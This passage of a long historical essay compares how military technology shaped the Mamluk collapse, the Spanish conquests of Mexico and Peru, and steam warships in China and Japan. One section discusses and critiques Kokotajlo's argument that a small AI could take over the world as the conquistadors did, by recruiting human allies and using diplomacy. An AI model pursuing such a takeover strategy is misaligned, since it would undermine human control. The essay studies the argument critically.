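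Fuess's first objection explains why the mamluks themselves kept their bows, but not why the sultans failed to build a large gun infantry beside them, as the Ottomans had. A shortage of metal would have limited cannon more than handguns, and the sultans could recruit gunmen from the cheapest slaves on the market, so the cavalry's hostility is the more likely obstacle. A weaker form of Ayalon's thesis therefore still holds, in which the sultans wanted guns but their own elite kept the gunmen few and politically weak.

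Much like the English in Normandy, the Mamluks also kept many of their cannon in the wrong place. In February 1516 al-Ghawri ordered 200 of them sent to Alexandria in case the Ottomans came by sea, about seven times as many as he took to Syria. An inventory of March 1517 lists more than 90 guns at Alexandria and about 100 usable ones at Rosetta, also on the coast.

### Numbers, money and betrayal

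One estimate that Fuess cites puts the number of mamluks, the elite cavalry, at 12,000 in the fourteenth century and only 4,000 to 6,000 in the fifteenth, after plague and economic decline. The Ottoman Empire could call on about 50,000 cavalrymen who held land in return for service, as well as its Janissaries. The Mamluks had also given up revenue in southern Anatolia when they made peace with the Ottomans in 1491, and after 1498 the Portuguese threatened their trade through the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Their bad relations with the Ottomans and Safavids made it harder to import new slaves.

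Marj Dabiq hurt the Mamluks more than the casualties alone suggest, because they could not train replacements in the five months before Raydaniyya, whereas the Ottomans could train a new gunman in a week.

Khayr Bey had secretly gone over to Selim before the battle of Marj Dabiq, so his betrayal had little to do with the effect of the guns there. According to the notes from Ankara University, he had written to al-Ghawri that an Ottoman envoy was coming to discuss peace, but al-Ghawri marched anyway. The governor of Damascus warned al-Ghawri about Khayr Bey, but the sultan did not act on the warning. Selim later made Khayr Bey governor of Egypt and Janbirdi al-Ghazali governor of Damascus. Offers of such posts gave Mamluk officers a way to keep their rank under the new regime.

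Ordinary Syrians had little reason to defend Mamluk rule. Al-Ghawri's troops had turned people in Aleppo out of their homes that summer, and the city welcomed Selim. In Damascus, Ibn Tulun wrote that fear of the conquering army did not keep residents away. Wray's *Book Challenges Readers To Witness History Sans the Modern Lens* reports that Ibn Tulun himself got close enough to see that Selim entered a bathhouse bearded and left clean-shaven.

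These causes are hard to rank, but they affected different parts of the collapse. Guns stopped the cavalry charges at Marj Dabiq, and Khayr Bey's desertion and the sultan's death helped turn a lost battle into the loss of Syria. After that, the shortage of trained cavalry left Tuman Bay with little to rebuild from.

### Why the Safavids survived

Selim had won a similar battle two years before, on 23 August 1514, against the Safavid ruler Shah Ismail I at Chaldiran in north-western Iran. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Čālderān* puts the Ottoman army at 140,000 men when it reached the frontier, of whom Selim left 40,000 behind, and the Safavid army at about 40,000. Two of Ismail's commanders knew Ottoman tactics and urged him to attack before the enemy had prepared a defence. Ismail thought this cowardly and waited. His cavalry then charged the Ottoman centre, where Janissaries and artillery were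 firing from behind a barrier of gun carriages. Ismail escaped with about 300 followers.

Selim entered the Safavid capital, Tabriz, in early September and left after about a week. A retreating Safavid governor had devastated the country on the way, and Selim had been short of supplies even before the battle. According to one Ottoman historian, the shortage was why he had left the 40,000 men behind. He wanted to winter in the Caucasus and attack again, but Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ottoman-Persian Relations i. Under Sultan Selim I and Shah Esmāʿil I* records that his army mutinied at the Aras River. Ismail was back in Tabriz within weeks. Further mutinies stopped Selim from resuming the war in 1515, and resistance from his troops stopped him again in 1518.

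The conditions Selim met on arrival probably explain the difference better than distance does, since Cairo is farther from Istanbul by land than Tabriz is. In Syria, a chain of cities surrendered to him, and he could stop in Damascus to plan the next stage. Around Tabriz, the land had been burned and winter was approaching. The Safavids could also withdraw to the Iranian plateau, while the Mamluks, as Fuess puts it, had no high mountains to hide behind. Both Mamluk sultans fought for territory they could not give up, and died as a result.

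The Safavids lost Diyarbakir and their influence in eastern Anatolia as a result of their defeat. Ismail, whose followers had believed him semi-divine, never led an army again.

The Safavids also began to copy the Ottomans. Ismail ordered fifty gun wagons modeled on one that had fallen into the Aras during the 1514 campaign, and in 1528 a Safavid wagon fort helped to defeat the Uzbeks at the battle of Jam. Haneda's *Iranian Safavid Armies* suggests that a firearms corps from this period was the beginning of the larger musket and artillery corps that Shah Abbas I later organized. The Safavids survived in 1514 because the Ottomans could not stay, not because of these changes, which came afterwards. They therefore had fourteen years to prepare for Jam, whereas Tuman Bay had five months to prepare for Raydaniyya.

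### Guns in the other Ottoman victories

In *War-Winning Weapons*, Ágoston (2013) examines how far firearms explain five Ottoman victories: the siege of Constantinople in 1453, Chaldiran, Marj Dabiq, Raydaniyya, and Mohács in 1526, which ended the medieval kingdom of Hungary. All five changed the region's borders or balance of power. Ravenna in 1512 and Marignano in 1515, two battles in Italy that historians also use to show the power of guns, had much smaller political effects. Guns may have helped to decide all seven, but the political effects of each victory depended on the loser's remaining resources and the winner's aims.

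Ágoston is also sceptical about siege guns in general, despite the improvements of the early fifteenth century. Few states could make large numbers of heavy bombards, and armies struggled to drag them over bad roads and often ran short of gunners, shot and powder. Castles commonly surrendered because they lacked defenders or food, or had no hope of relief. Constantinople is one of the better examples of the guns' effectiveness, because the Ottomans broke through some of the strongest walls in Europe in under eight weeks. But by 1453 the Byzantine Empire was little more than the city and a few outlying territories, and perhaps 7,000 or 8,000 men had to defend all the city's walls against an army many times larger.

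Hungary's defeat at Mohács shows that knowing about a weapon was not enough to save a state. The Hungarians had used wagon forts before the Ottomans did, but they still lost to an Ottoman army that had chained its cannon together. *Firearms and Military Adaptation* (Ágoston, 2014) lists good intelligence, leadership, supply and large professional armies among the reasons for Ottoman success, alongside the combined use of guns, wagon forts and cavalry. The Ottomans had far more men as well as better firepower at Constantinople, Chaldiran and Mohács, so we cannot tell from these victories what the guns would have done alone.

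A list of victories also leaves out the war of 1485–1491, when the Mamluks faced large numbers of Janissaries with handguns and beat the Ottomans in several major battles. In 1486 they captured the Ottoman commander, the sultan's son-in-law, and in 1488 they won again near Adana. This is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of firearms than it seems, because the Ottomans were also fighting in the Balkans and may not have used wagon forts against the Mamluks. After the war, the Ottomans put more Janissaries in the centre of their line, cast more cannon and adapted the wagon fort for use in the east.

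## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, 1519–1572

Unlike the Ottomans, who had a large empire behind them when they destroyed the Mamluk sultanate, the Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires over the next two decades began with only a few hundred men. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500, and Francisco Pizarro marched into Peru in 1532 with 168. According to Parrott and Ágoston (2025), historians have conventionally treated the two conquests as the model of European weapons and organization defeating much larger states. Their *Introduction to volume III* of the Cambridge History of War sets out to challenge that view. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) uses the conquests to argue that a small AI might take over the world without an enormous technological lead.

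### Cortés in Mexico

The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, led by the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, that collected tribute from several million people. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in Lake Texcoco. Kokotajlo puts its population at more than 200,000, though his numbers come from Wikipedia and are approximate.

Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)* dates the arrival of Cortés's eleven ships on the Gulf coast to 22 April 1519. He had 13 horses, a few cannon, and a licence to explore and take captives, but not to conquer. On the way inland he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, where he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. It is hard to know how much he ruled, because much of the story comes from Cortés himself. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on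 Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, describes Cortés's letters to Charles V as briefs written to advance his cause.

In the spring of 1520 a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés. Cortés left about 200 men in Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital, surprised Narváez near the coast and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, the men in the capital massacred a group of nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the uprising, and on 30 June the Mexica drove Cortés out, inflicting heavy losses on his army.

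Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala and spent the following months winning over the Mexica's subject towns. When the final attack on Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The city fell in August, about 28 months after Cortés arrived.

### Pizarro in Peru

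The Inca Empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it had just fought a civil war when Pizarro arrived. The emperor Huayna Capac died of an epidemic disease in about 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought for the throne, and Atahualpa won. In November 1532 he agreed to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca, and his attendants came unarmed. Pizarro's men ambushed them, killed a great many and took Atahualpa prisoner.

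Atahualpa continued to give orders from captivity, and his generals obeyed them, which kept the Spaniards alive for months. The Spaniards executed him in 1533, allied with Incas who had opposed him, and entered the capital, Cuzco, about a year after the ambush. They then ruled through Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac. Manco escaped and led a large rebellion in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.

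Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains north-west of Cuzco, where he and his sons maintained an independent Inca state until the Spaniards conquered it in 1572. The defeat time for Peru is therefore one year if we count to the loss of the capital and forty if we count to the end of the last Inca state. The Spaniards had the advantage for most of those forty years, although they spent some of that time fighting each other.

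### Steel, horses, guns and ships

Few of the Spaniards' weapons were new. Europeans and Asians had fought with cavalry and iron blades for well over a thousand years, but no army in the Americas had faced them before. One objection to Parker's thesis, which Fletcher also describes in *The Firearm Revolution*, is that Europeans made little use of their newest military methods overseas. The Spaniards' weapons mostly support that objection.

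After writing his 2020 post, Kokotajlo read William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests and published his conclusions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He ranks horses as the most important Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. Horsemen could break up infantry in the open and ride straight at its commanders. The usual defence is a dense formation of men with long pikes, which the Aztecs never quite mastered. Kokotajlo thinks pikes were probably the most important thing they could have used to stop the Spanish.

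The main Aztec hand weapon was the *macuahuitl*, a wooden sword edged with obsidian (volcanic glass). One reader of the follow-up pointed out that it was about as long and sharp as a steel sword and could cut through a man or a horse. But it did little against mail, and its blades broke when they hit steel. A steel sword was also lighter, so men could fight closer together. The Aztecs added to their disadvantage by trying to capture enemies for sacrifice when they could have killed them.

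Handguns mattered little in Mexico, but cannon were more useful, mainly for knocking down fortifications. Ships were so important that Kokotajlo wonders whether Cortés could have won without them. An army could reach Tenochtitlan on foot only along narrow causeways, where men in canoes could attack it from both sides. A shipbuilder in Cortés's force oversaw the building of thirteen brigantines, small sailing vessels that carried cannon. The brigantines protected the causeways and kept canoes from bringing food into the city. The Spanish relied on allies for this advantage too, since Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts over the mountains.

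In Peru, ships played no part once Pizarro had landed, and guns mattered even less than in Mexico. Kokotajlo again ranks horses first. But at Cajamarca, surprise probably mattered as much as any weapon, and Pizarro was better informed. He had talked to Cortés before he sailed, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

Prescott's books are old, and another reader warned Kokotajlo that historians have since found many more documents and changed their interpretations. The exact order of the ranking is therefore weak evidence. The low rank of handguns is more reliable, because Cortés and Pizarro had few of them.

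### Smallpox

Smallpox was already killing people in the Caribbean when Cortés sailed. *Indigenous Mexico* reports that it broke out on Hispaniola in December 1518 and had killed a third of the remaining native population by the following May. Narváez's expedition brought it to Mexico in April or May 1520, and a Spanish judge who travelled with the fleet blamed native Cubans on board for carrying it. The disease spread slowly inland, reached Tenochtitlan in September or October, and lasted about sixty days there.

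McCaa puts the share of people in central Mexico who died in the smallpox outbreak between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the midpoint. He was answering the historian Francis Brooks, who had argued that the outbreak was no worse than those in Europe. In Spain almost everyone caught smallpox in childhood, so there were always adults who could nurse the sick. In Mexico everyone fell ill at once, and many people starved because nobody could feed them. An epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 shows how much nursing can matter. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, but a settlement about half as large that refused it lost 163.

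Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had entered the city, seized its ruler and been driven out, so it can't explain his early success. But it could well have helped him in 1521. The Nahuatl account of the epidemic describes the Mexica warriors as greatly weakened, and a Spanish veteran of the siege testified that the deaths had hastened the end of the fighting.

Smallpox struck both sides but did more political damage to the Mexica. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after a reign of eighty days. A new Mexica ruler usually raided subject towns to establish his authority over them, but Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this before Cortés began winning those towns over one by one. The Tlaxcalans also lost leaders, including Maxixcatzin, who had persuaded them to stay with the Spaniards after the disaster of 30 June. By the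 time he died, however, the alliance was firm. Cortés wrote that the peoples who had lost their chiefs asked him to name new ones.

The evidence for smallpox in Peru is much weaker. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (British Academy, 1993) treats the disease's arrival in the Andes before Pizarro as well documented. But *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the evidence for any smallpox epidemic there before 1558 "thin and contradictory", and notes that few chronicles clearly attribute Huayna Capac's death to the disease.

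In July 2026 a team led from Trinity College Dublin published the first smallpox DNA from the Inca realm. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that the team found the virus in two of thirteen people from a cemetery in northern Chile, and that its lineage had split from a European branch in about 1296. The discovery confirms that Europeans brought smallpox to the region, but it does not establish when they did. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* dates the two burials only to between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries.

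The deaths of Huayna Capac and his heir led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It is uncertain what killed Huayna Capac. Some writers have suggested bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes, in which case Europeans had no part in starting the war.

### Allies and captive rulers

Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, and possibly less. Nearly all the fighters on both sides belonged to native coalitions, which were fairly evenly matched in numbers. Many of Cortés's allies had paid tribute to the Mexica or fought for years to avoid paying it. One military history that McCaa quotes calls Cortés's victory "more political than military", because he broke up the Mexica's alliances and gained tens of thousands of soldiers.

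Pizarro found similar support. The Incas had conquered many of their provinces only a few generations earlier, and CIDRAP describes rebellions there during the civil war. Atahualpa's enemies within the Inca elite also had good reason to welcome his captors.

Seizing the ruler worked better in Peru than in Mexico. The Mexica chose a new ruler and expelled the Spaniards, while Atahualpa's generals held off attacking for months. Shah Ismail, by contrast, was able to keep ruling after his crushing defeat at Chaldiran because he escaped. But capturing Atahualpa would have achieved much less if a rival faction had not been ready to replace him.

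### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was replying to the view that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. He added a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who in 1506 helped the king of Portugal plan to control Indian Ocean trade by capturing ports around the ocean. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was often heavily outnumbered, and some of his opponents had more cannon. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513.

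Kokotajlo thinks the three conquests took skill in strategy and diplomacy as well as technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He attributes the invaders' skill to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades.

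He concludes that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, a modest lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of its target and serious internal divisions. An AI might therefore need only better software and shrewder diplomacy to do the same, and could work through human allies as Cortés worked through the Tlaxcalans.

### Objections and replies

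Most critics of the post pointed to disease. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from an epidemic, that Cortés got a long way before smallpox arrived, and that the disease killed his allies too. He also argued that the Spaniards would have been hugely outnumbered even if nine tenths of the population had died. One critic answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls much further than its numbers. The post for a time limited its conclusion to periods of chaos, but Kokotajlo withdrew that caveat after reading several histories.

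In Mexico, the timing supports Kokotajlo, and so do the lower death rates McCaa gives. But the critic's point about leadership is also right, as Cuitlahuac's death shows. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo puts Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox at more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50. Over much of that wide range, the conquest would count as lucky.

The Spaniards' dependence on local allies is less damaging to Kokotajlo's argument, because diplomacy is part of his explanation. Cortés had perhaps 100,000 native soldiers on his side at Tenochtitlan, so his victory there is not so surprising. It is harder to explain why the Spaniards, and not the Tlaxcalans, ended up in charge. Kokotajlo credits cunning in part, and concedes that disease may have helped the Spaniards to dominate their allies afterwards. Both the Spaniards and their allies lost people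 in Mexico, but only the Spaniards could bring in more people, horses and weapons from overseas. Later epidemics increased this advantage every decade. McCaa estimates that central Mexico lost more than half its population over the century, and probably more than three quarters.

Kokotajlo's answer to the charge that he chose his examples selectively is weaker. He says he had never heard of Albuquerque until the morning he began writing, and found him by predicting that a third such conqueror must exist. This was a real prediction, but he was still selecting for success because he was looking for a conqueror who had succeeded. He adds that there were few failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean. But Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals, and he did not secure Hormuz until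 1515.

A reader of the follow-up also pointed out that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and less in China, and that the Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya than with the Aztecs because the Maya had no single empire to capture. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. In Chile, the Mapuche adopted horses and stayed largely outside Spanish control. The Maya and the Mapuche faced the same steel and cavalry as the Incas and caught the same diseases.

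The same reader objected that "conquest" was the wrong word because most people in Mexico and Peru did not come under real Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that a people is conquered once it loses any realistic chance of expelling the invader, even if the worst effects take another century. By that test, Peru was probably conquered when Manco's siege of Cuzco failed, some four years after Cajamarca and long before Vilcabamba fell.

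His claim that a modest technological lead is enough has the least support, because none of the three men overthrew an empire with one. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel weapons, cavalry or ocean-going ships, and these are very large gaps compared with the other cases, in which both sides knew about guns. Albuquerque's opponents were much closer to him in technology. His main advantage was at sea, and Parrott and Ágoston regard the gun-armed sailing warship as unarguably a European development. He used this advantage to take ports, including Malacca, a sultan's capital, in 1511, but he never tried to conquer a large empire on land. Cortés and Pizarro do show that an invader can start with far fewer resources than its target and still win, if enough of the target's subjects and neighbours want it to fall.

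## Steam warships in China and Japan, 1839–1895

Sailing ships armed with guns helped Albuquerque take ports around the Indian Ocean but gave Europeans little power inland. They could not sail straight into the wind, and the largest needed about twenty feet of water. The rulers of China and Japan could therefore treat European fleets as a threat to only a few harbours. In the 1840s, steamers began to carry naval guns up China's rivers.

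The Qing dynasty, which had ruled China since 1644, lost its first war with Britain in three years but stayed in power until 1912. Japan's military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, never fought a full-scale war with a Western power, yet it fell within fifteen years of the arrival of American steamers. The government that replaced it defeated China in 1894–95.

### What steam added to naval guns

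A steamer could go up a river against wind and current, stop where its guns were most useful, and tow sailing ships to places they could not reach alone. The British had used a small steamer, the *Diana*, on the rivers of Burma in the war of 1824–26. Preparation time was short, about seventeen years from the *Diana*'s use in Burma to the first river battles in China.

The best-known of the China steamers was the *Nemesis*. The East India Company, which ruled much of India for Britain, ordered it and several other iron steamers when war looked likely in 1839. *Narrative of the Voyages and Services of the Nemesis*, Hall and Bernard's account based on the captain's notes, describes the order as partly an experiment. No iron steamer had rounded the Cape of Good Hope, and the Company also wanted to know whether such ships would be useful on Indian rivers.

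The *Nemesis* was 184 feet long but needed only six feet of water to float fully loaded, and little more than five feet in ordinary service. A flat-bottomed ship this shallow drifts sideways and steers badly at sea, so the builders fitted two wooden keels that the crew could lower five feet below the hull, and an extra rudder that reached the same depth. Iron walls divided the hull into seven watertight compartments. On the second day of the voyage the ship hit a rock off Cornwall, perhaps because the iron hull had disturbed the compasses. The crew pumped out the flooded compartment, plugged the hole from inside and sailed on.

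The *Nemesis* could carry guns into water too shallow for a standard British ship of the line, which had 74 guns. But it had only two large guns, 32-pounders on pivots, along with some small brass guns and a rocket tube. It burned about eleven tons of coal a day and could carry about 130 tons, enough for twelve days, so it relied on slower ships to bring its fuel.

### From the Pearl River to the Grand Canal

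The First Opium War began after a Chinese commissioner, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton in 1839. A British fleet reached China in mid-1840 and soon took the island of Zhoushan, off the central coast, before the *Nemesis* arrived.

The *Nemesis* first fought on 7 January 1841, at the Chuenpi forts near the mouth of the Pearl River, which leads to Canton. According to The Victorian Web, it landed 600 Indian soldiers and shelled the defences while three 74-gun ships waited farther out. The steamer then entered shallow water to attack a group of war junks. It opened fire from within 500 yards, and its first rocket blew up one of the largest junks with everyone on board, according to a contemporary account reproduced on the site.

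In March the *Nemesis* led a small force through a winding channel between Macao and Canton that the Chinese had thought too shallow for foreign warships. In three days the British destroyed nine junks and captured six forts and 105 guns, with three of their own men wounded. By May they were in a position to take Canton, and its officials paid a large ransom.

The Qing court still did not accept Britain's terms, so in 1842 the British went up the Yangzi, where steamers towed the sailing warships into position. According to Naval Gazing (2019), Shanghai fell quickly, and the fleet then took Chinkiang (now Zhenjiang), where the river meets the Grand Canal. Barges on the canal carried grain taxes from the south to the court in Peking. With the canal cut, the court made peace about a month later. Under the Treaty of Nanking, China gave Hong Kong to Britain, opened five ports to trade and paid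 an indemnity.

In a 1979 article, the historian Daniel Headrick made the best-known argument for the importance of steam. As *Imperialism and War Technology* summarizes it, river steamboats let a fairly small force control large parts of a country that depended on its waterways, and were a major reason for Britain's victory. The same article credits them with opening up Africa, where quinine also helped by protecting crews from malaria.

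The campaign of 1842 supports Headrick better than the earlier fighting does. Sailing ships and infantry had taken Zhoushan without the *Nemesis*, which a Bookish.Asia review of a history of the ship calls "one small ship in a large fleet". British gunnery was also much more accurate, and Qing troops had to defend a very long coast. Two years of victories along that coast had not produced a settlement, but the attack on the canal did. Sailing ships would have struggled to make that attack alone, because they would have had to wait for good winds and risk grounding within range of Chinese guns.

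Rapids stopped the steamers about a thousand miles up the Yangzi. *Rapids as compasses* (Pan 2024) describes currents above Yichang so steep that tens or hundreds of men on the bank had to haul each boat upstream with bamboo ropes. In 1876 the Qing government provisionally agreed to open Chongqing to foreign trade, but only once a steamship could reach it. When the British merchant Archibald Little proposed to try in 1887, boatmen threatened to attack his ship all along the route. He put off the voyage for a decade, partly because of the threats and partly because his steamer was not good enough. Pan criticizes Headrick for treating steam navigation as a system that Europeans developed and exported. On the upper Yangzi, foreigners had to redesign their ships for the rapids and rely on local pilots to navigate.

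Britain's limited aims also help explain why the Qing survived. The British wanted trade, compensation and diplomatic concessions, and they needed a Chinese government to grant them. In the Second Opium War of 1856–60, Britain and France occupied Peking, then signed another treaty and left the dynasty on the throne. Western governments later gave the Qing some help against the Taiping rebels, whose victory might have endangered the new treaties.

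### The fall of the shogunate

Unlike China, Japan had a warning. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) reports that the Qing defeat alerted Japanese leaders to the danger, and that the shogunate decided to avoid war with the Western powers. But the shogunate made no substantial changes to its defences for the next eleven years. About 260 feudal lords ran their own domains and disagreed about what to do, and money was short.

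In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered the bay of Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, with two steamers towing two sailing warships. Edo depended on food shipped by sea, so a blockade could have starved it. Perry demanded relations with Japan and returned the next year with a larger squadron. The shogunate signed a treaty without a fight, and further treaties in 1858 opened more ports and took away Japan's control of its tariffs.

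These concessions made the shogunate look weak. Its opponents adopted the slogan "Revere the Emperor, drive out the barbarians", and two large domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Chōshū, came into conflict with Western warships. A British squadron bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of Satsuma, in 1863 after Satsuma men had killed an English merchant. Chōshū fired on foreign ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and in 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships destroyed its batteries there. Both domains then gave up on expelling foreigners by force and began to buy Western ships and rifles.

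The shogunate, too, began to form Western-style infantry, cavalry and artillery units after 1862. It brought in French instructors, but they trained only 250 people, according to Haym and Motin. In 1866 the shogunate sent a large army against Chōshū but failed to defeat its smaller force, which had better rifles and had trained commoners to fight beside samurai, the hereditary warrior class. The shogun formally gave up his powers in November 1867. His troops lost to Satsuma and Chōshū near Kyoto in January 1868, despite outnumbering them about three to one, and Edo surrendered that spring.

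Perry did not intend to overthrow the shogun, and his ships sank nothing. But the shogun's rivals saw from the steamers that he could not protect the country, and Western trade let them buy modern weapons to use against him. His defeat took about three months counting from the battle near Kyoto, or nearly fifteen years counting from Perry's arrival. The regime fell, but Japan adapted and stayed independent.

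### Two programmes of reform

The Qing began their own programme, which they called Self-Strengthening, in 1861, after the occupation of Peking. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) lists its main projects, including arsenals, shipyards, mines, military and naval academies, and schools to translate Western science. Provincial leaders ran much of the programme. The most powerful of them, Li Hongzhang, built up an army and a fleet in the north.

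Copying Western ships was difficult at first because Chinese engineers lacked machine tools and technical drawings. Western ships were also improving quickly. The *Nemesis* was no longer cutting-edge by the Burma war of 1853 and mostly did transport and towing, according to a review quoted by the University of Chicago Press. Even a perfect Chinese copy built after the Opium War would have been outdated within about a decade.

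China could also buy ships abroad, and by the 1880s it had some of the best in Asia. It was slower to change its government. The court did not introduce general conscription or reform the land tax, and the coastal provinces kept separate fleets. When a French squadron destroyed the southern fleet at Fuzhou in 1884, the northern fleet largely stayed out of the war.

Japan's new Meiji government first centralized authority. In 1869 the lords surrendered their domains to the emperor, and in 1871 the government started replacing the domains with prefectures under its own officials. It took over the domains' debts and cut the samurai's stipends. A new land tax fell on individual owners instead of whole villages. This gave the government a steadier income and removed the unit through which peasants had organized protests.

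In 1873 Japan's government introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special claim to military service. The government modelled its navy on Britain's and its army at first on France's. Many of the new leaders were samurai, so they were abolishing the privileges of their own class. The Mamluk cavalry, facing a similar threat to their rank, had attacked the sultan's gunmen. Some samurai rebelled too, most seriously in Satsuma in 1877, but the conscript army defeated them.

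Koyama and colleagues point out that ordinary Japanese also resisted the reforms, so popular enthusiasm for change does not explain the difference between the two countries. Japan's government usually pressed ahead despite opposition, while in China officials attacked reformers as traitors and local unrest could stop a project. China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line near Shanghai, was dismantled in 1877, a year after it opened.

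### The war of 1894–1895

China and Japan went to war in the summer of 1894 over Korea, which had long deferred to China. Both sides now had modern steam warships. China's northern fleet included two German-built ironclads that were larger and better armoured than any Japanese ship, and many foreign observers expected China to win.

The Japanese fleet was faster, and more of its guns were quick-firing. In September it met China's northern fleet off the mouth of the Yalu River and sank or wrecked five ships without losing any of its own. The Chinese ironclads survived heavy fire but were short of good ammunition. Japanese troops took the naval base at Port Arthur in November and the northern fleet's last refuge, Weihaiwei, in February 1895. China's other fleets again gave little help. In the peace treaty of April, China gave up Taiwan, recognized Korea's independence and agreed to pay a huge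 indemnity.

China could not build a ship like the *Nemesis*, but in 1894 it lost to Japan, which had bought many of its ships from the same European yards as China. Japan's advantages were in its methods and organization, Krepinevich's other elements. China clearly lost its leading position in East Asia in this war, which lasted nine months but came more than fifty years after the *Nemesis* first fired on Chinese forts.

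### Why Japan adapted faster

Tax revenue is part of the answer. According to *Fiscal Policy and Institutions in Imperial China*, the Qing kept total agricultural taxes fixed for most of their rule, even though the population and the economy nearly tripled. *A Comparison between China and Japan in Land System and Tax* estimates that before the war of 1894 China's farm output was 9.4 times Japan's, but its land tax revenue was 1.3 times Japan's. By these figures, Japan's land tax took about seven times as large a share of farm output as China's.

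These numbers show that China could in principle have paid for much more, but they don't explain why the Qing did not raise the tax. Part of the gap was older than steamships, since the shogunate's revenue had kept pace with Japan's population while Qing revenue shrank after 1750. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* credits him with showing how much the Meiji reformers inherited from the shogunate. It objects to his emphasis on the Japanese state's desire for development, since Li Hongzhang and others in China wanted development too.

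Rebellion made reform harder for the Qing. The Taiping war of 1850–64 killed many millions and devastated some of China's richest provinces. To win it, the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and gave them more control over taxes. It never fully took these powers back, and it came to depend on regional commanders. Japan's civil war of 1868–69 was far smaller, and it put the reformers in charge of a new central government.

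Haym and Motin think the deeper cause was each country's past position. China had dominated Asia for centuries, so its officials trusted the institutions that had served them well, and many had careers that depended on them. Haym and Motin call this "embeddedness". Japan had been weak for a long time, so its leaders had less faith in the old system and less reason to defend it. In the 1860s, Chinese conservatives still believed that China had lost to the Europeans because it had shown restraint, and that it could beat them if it really tried.

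This explains China's first twenty years better than Japan's. If long weakness makes leaders quick to reform, the shogunate should have acted on the news from China in the 1840s. It did little, and thorough reform came only after its overthrow. The independence of the domains helped, because Satsuma and Chōshū could arm and reorganize without the shogun's consent. A more united Japan might have had no such rivals ready to take over.

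Koyama and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the two countries and the number of fronts they had to defend. They model a country as a line along which a government's power weakens with distance from its capital. If the only threat comes from one end, as when China's main enemies were the nomads of the northern steppe, a single strong centre near that end works well. If threats come from both ends, a small country can still pool its resources and respond from one centre. In a large country, a single centre is too far from at least one of the threats, so rulers have reason to hand power to the regions, and reform becomes harder to carry out. Very weak states may collapse whatever they do. In the model, medium-sized states like Japan therefore have the most to gain from centralizing.

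China's position after 1842 fits the model well. Britain and France threatened the south and the coast, and Russia was advancing in the north. In 1858, while fighting the British and French, China gave Russia 600,000 square kilometres to avoid a second war. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to spend more on the navy or on the land frontier, a choice Japan did not face because it is a group of islands.

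Haym and Motin draw the opposite conclusion from the same geography, arguing that China, with powerful empires on its land borders, should have felt more threatened than an island country and so reformed sooner. But by 1874 senior Chinese officials did feel threatened, and they disagreed about which threat to address first, which favours the size explanation for the later decades. It is hard to separate the two theories any further by comparing only these two countries, because China was both larger and more dominant. A better test would be a large country with a history of weakness or a small one that had long dominated its region.

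The first shock also seemed more distant to the Qing court than to the shogunate. The Opium War threatened Peking's grain supply, but the fighting never came near the city, and the court could regard the treaty as a way to keep foreigners at a few distant ports. Perry's steamers appeared in the shogun's own bay, and the Japanese already knew what such ships had done to China. The Qing began Self-Strengthening only after foreign troops had occupied Peking, and their defeat by Japan in 1895 shook them much more. In 1901, after another foreign invasion, the court announced Meiji-style reforms of government, schools and the army. Ten years later troops mutinied at Wuchang, on the Yangzi, and province after province declared independence from the dynasty.

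## Britain's navy and the change to ironclads and dreadnoughts, 1858–1914

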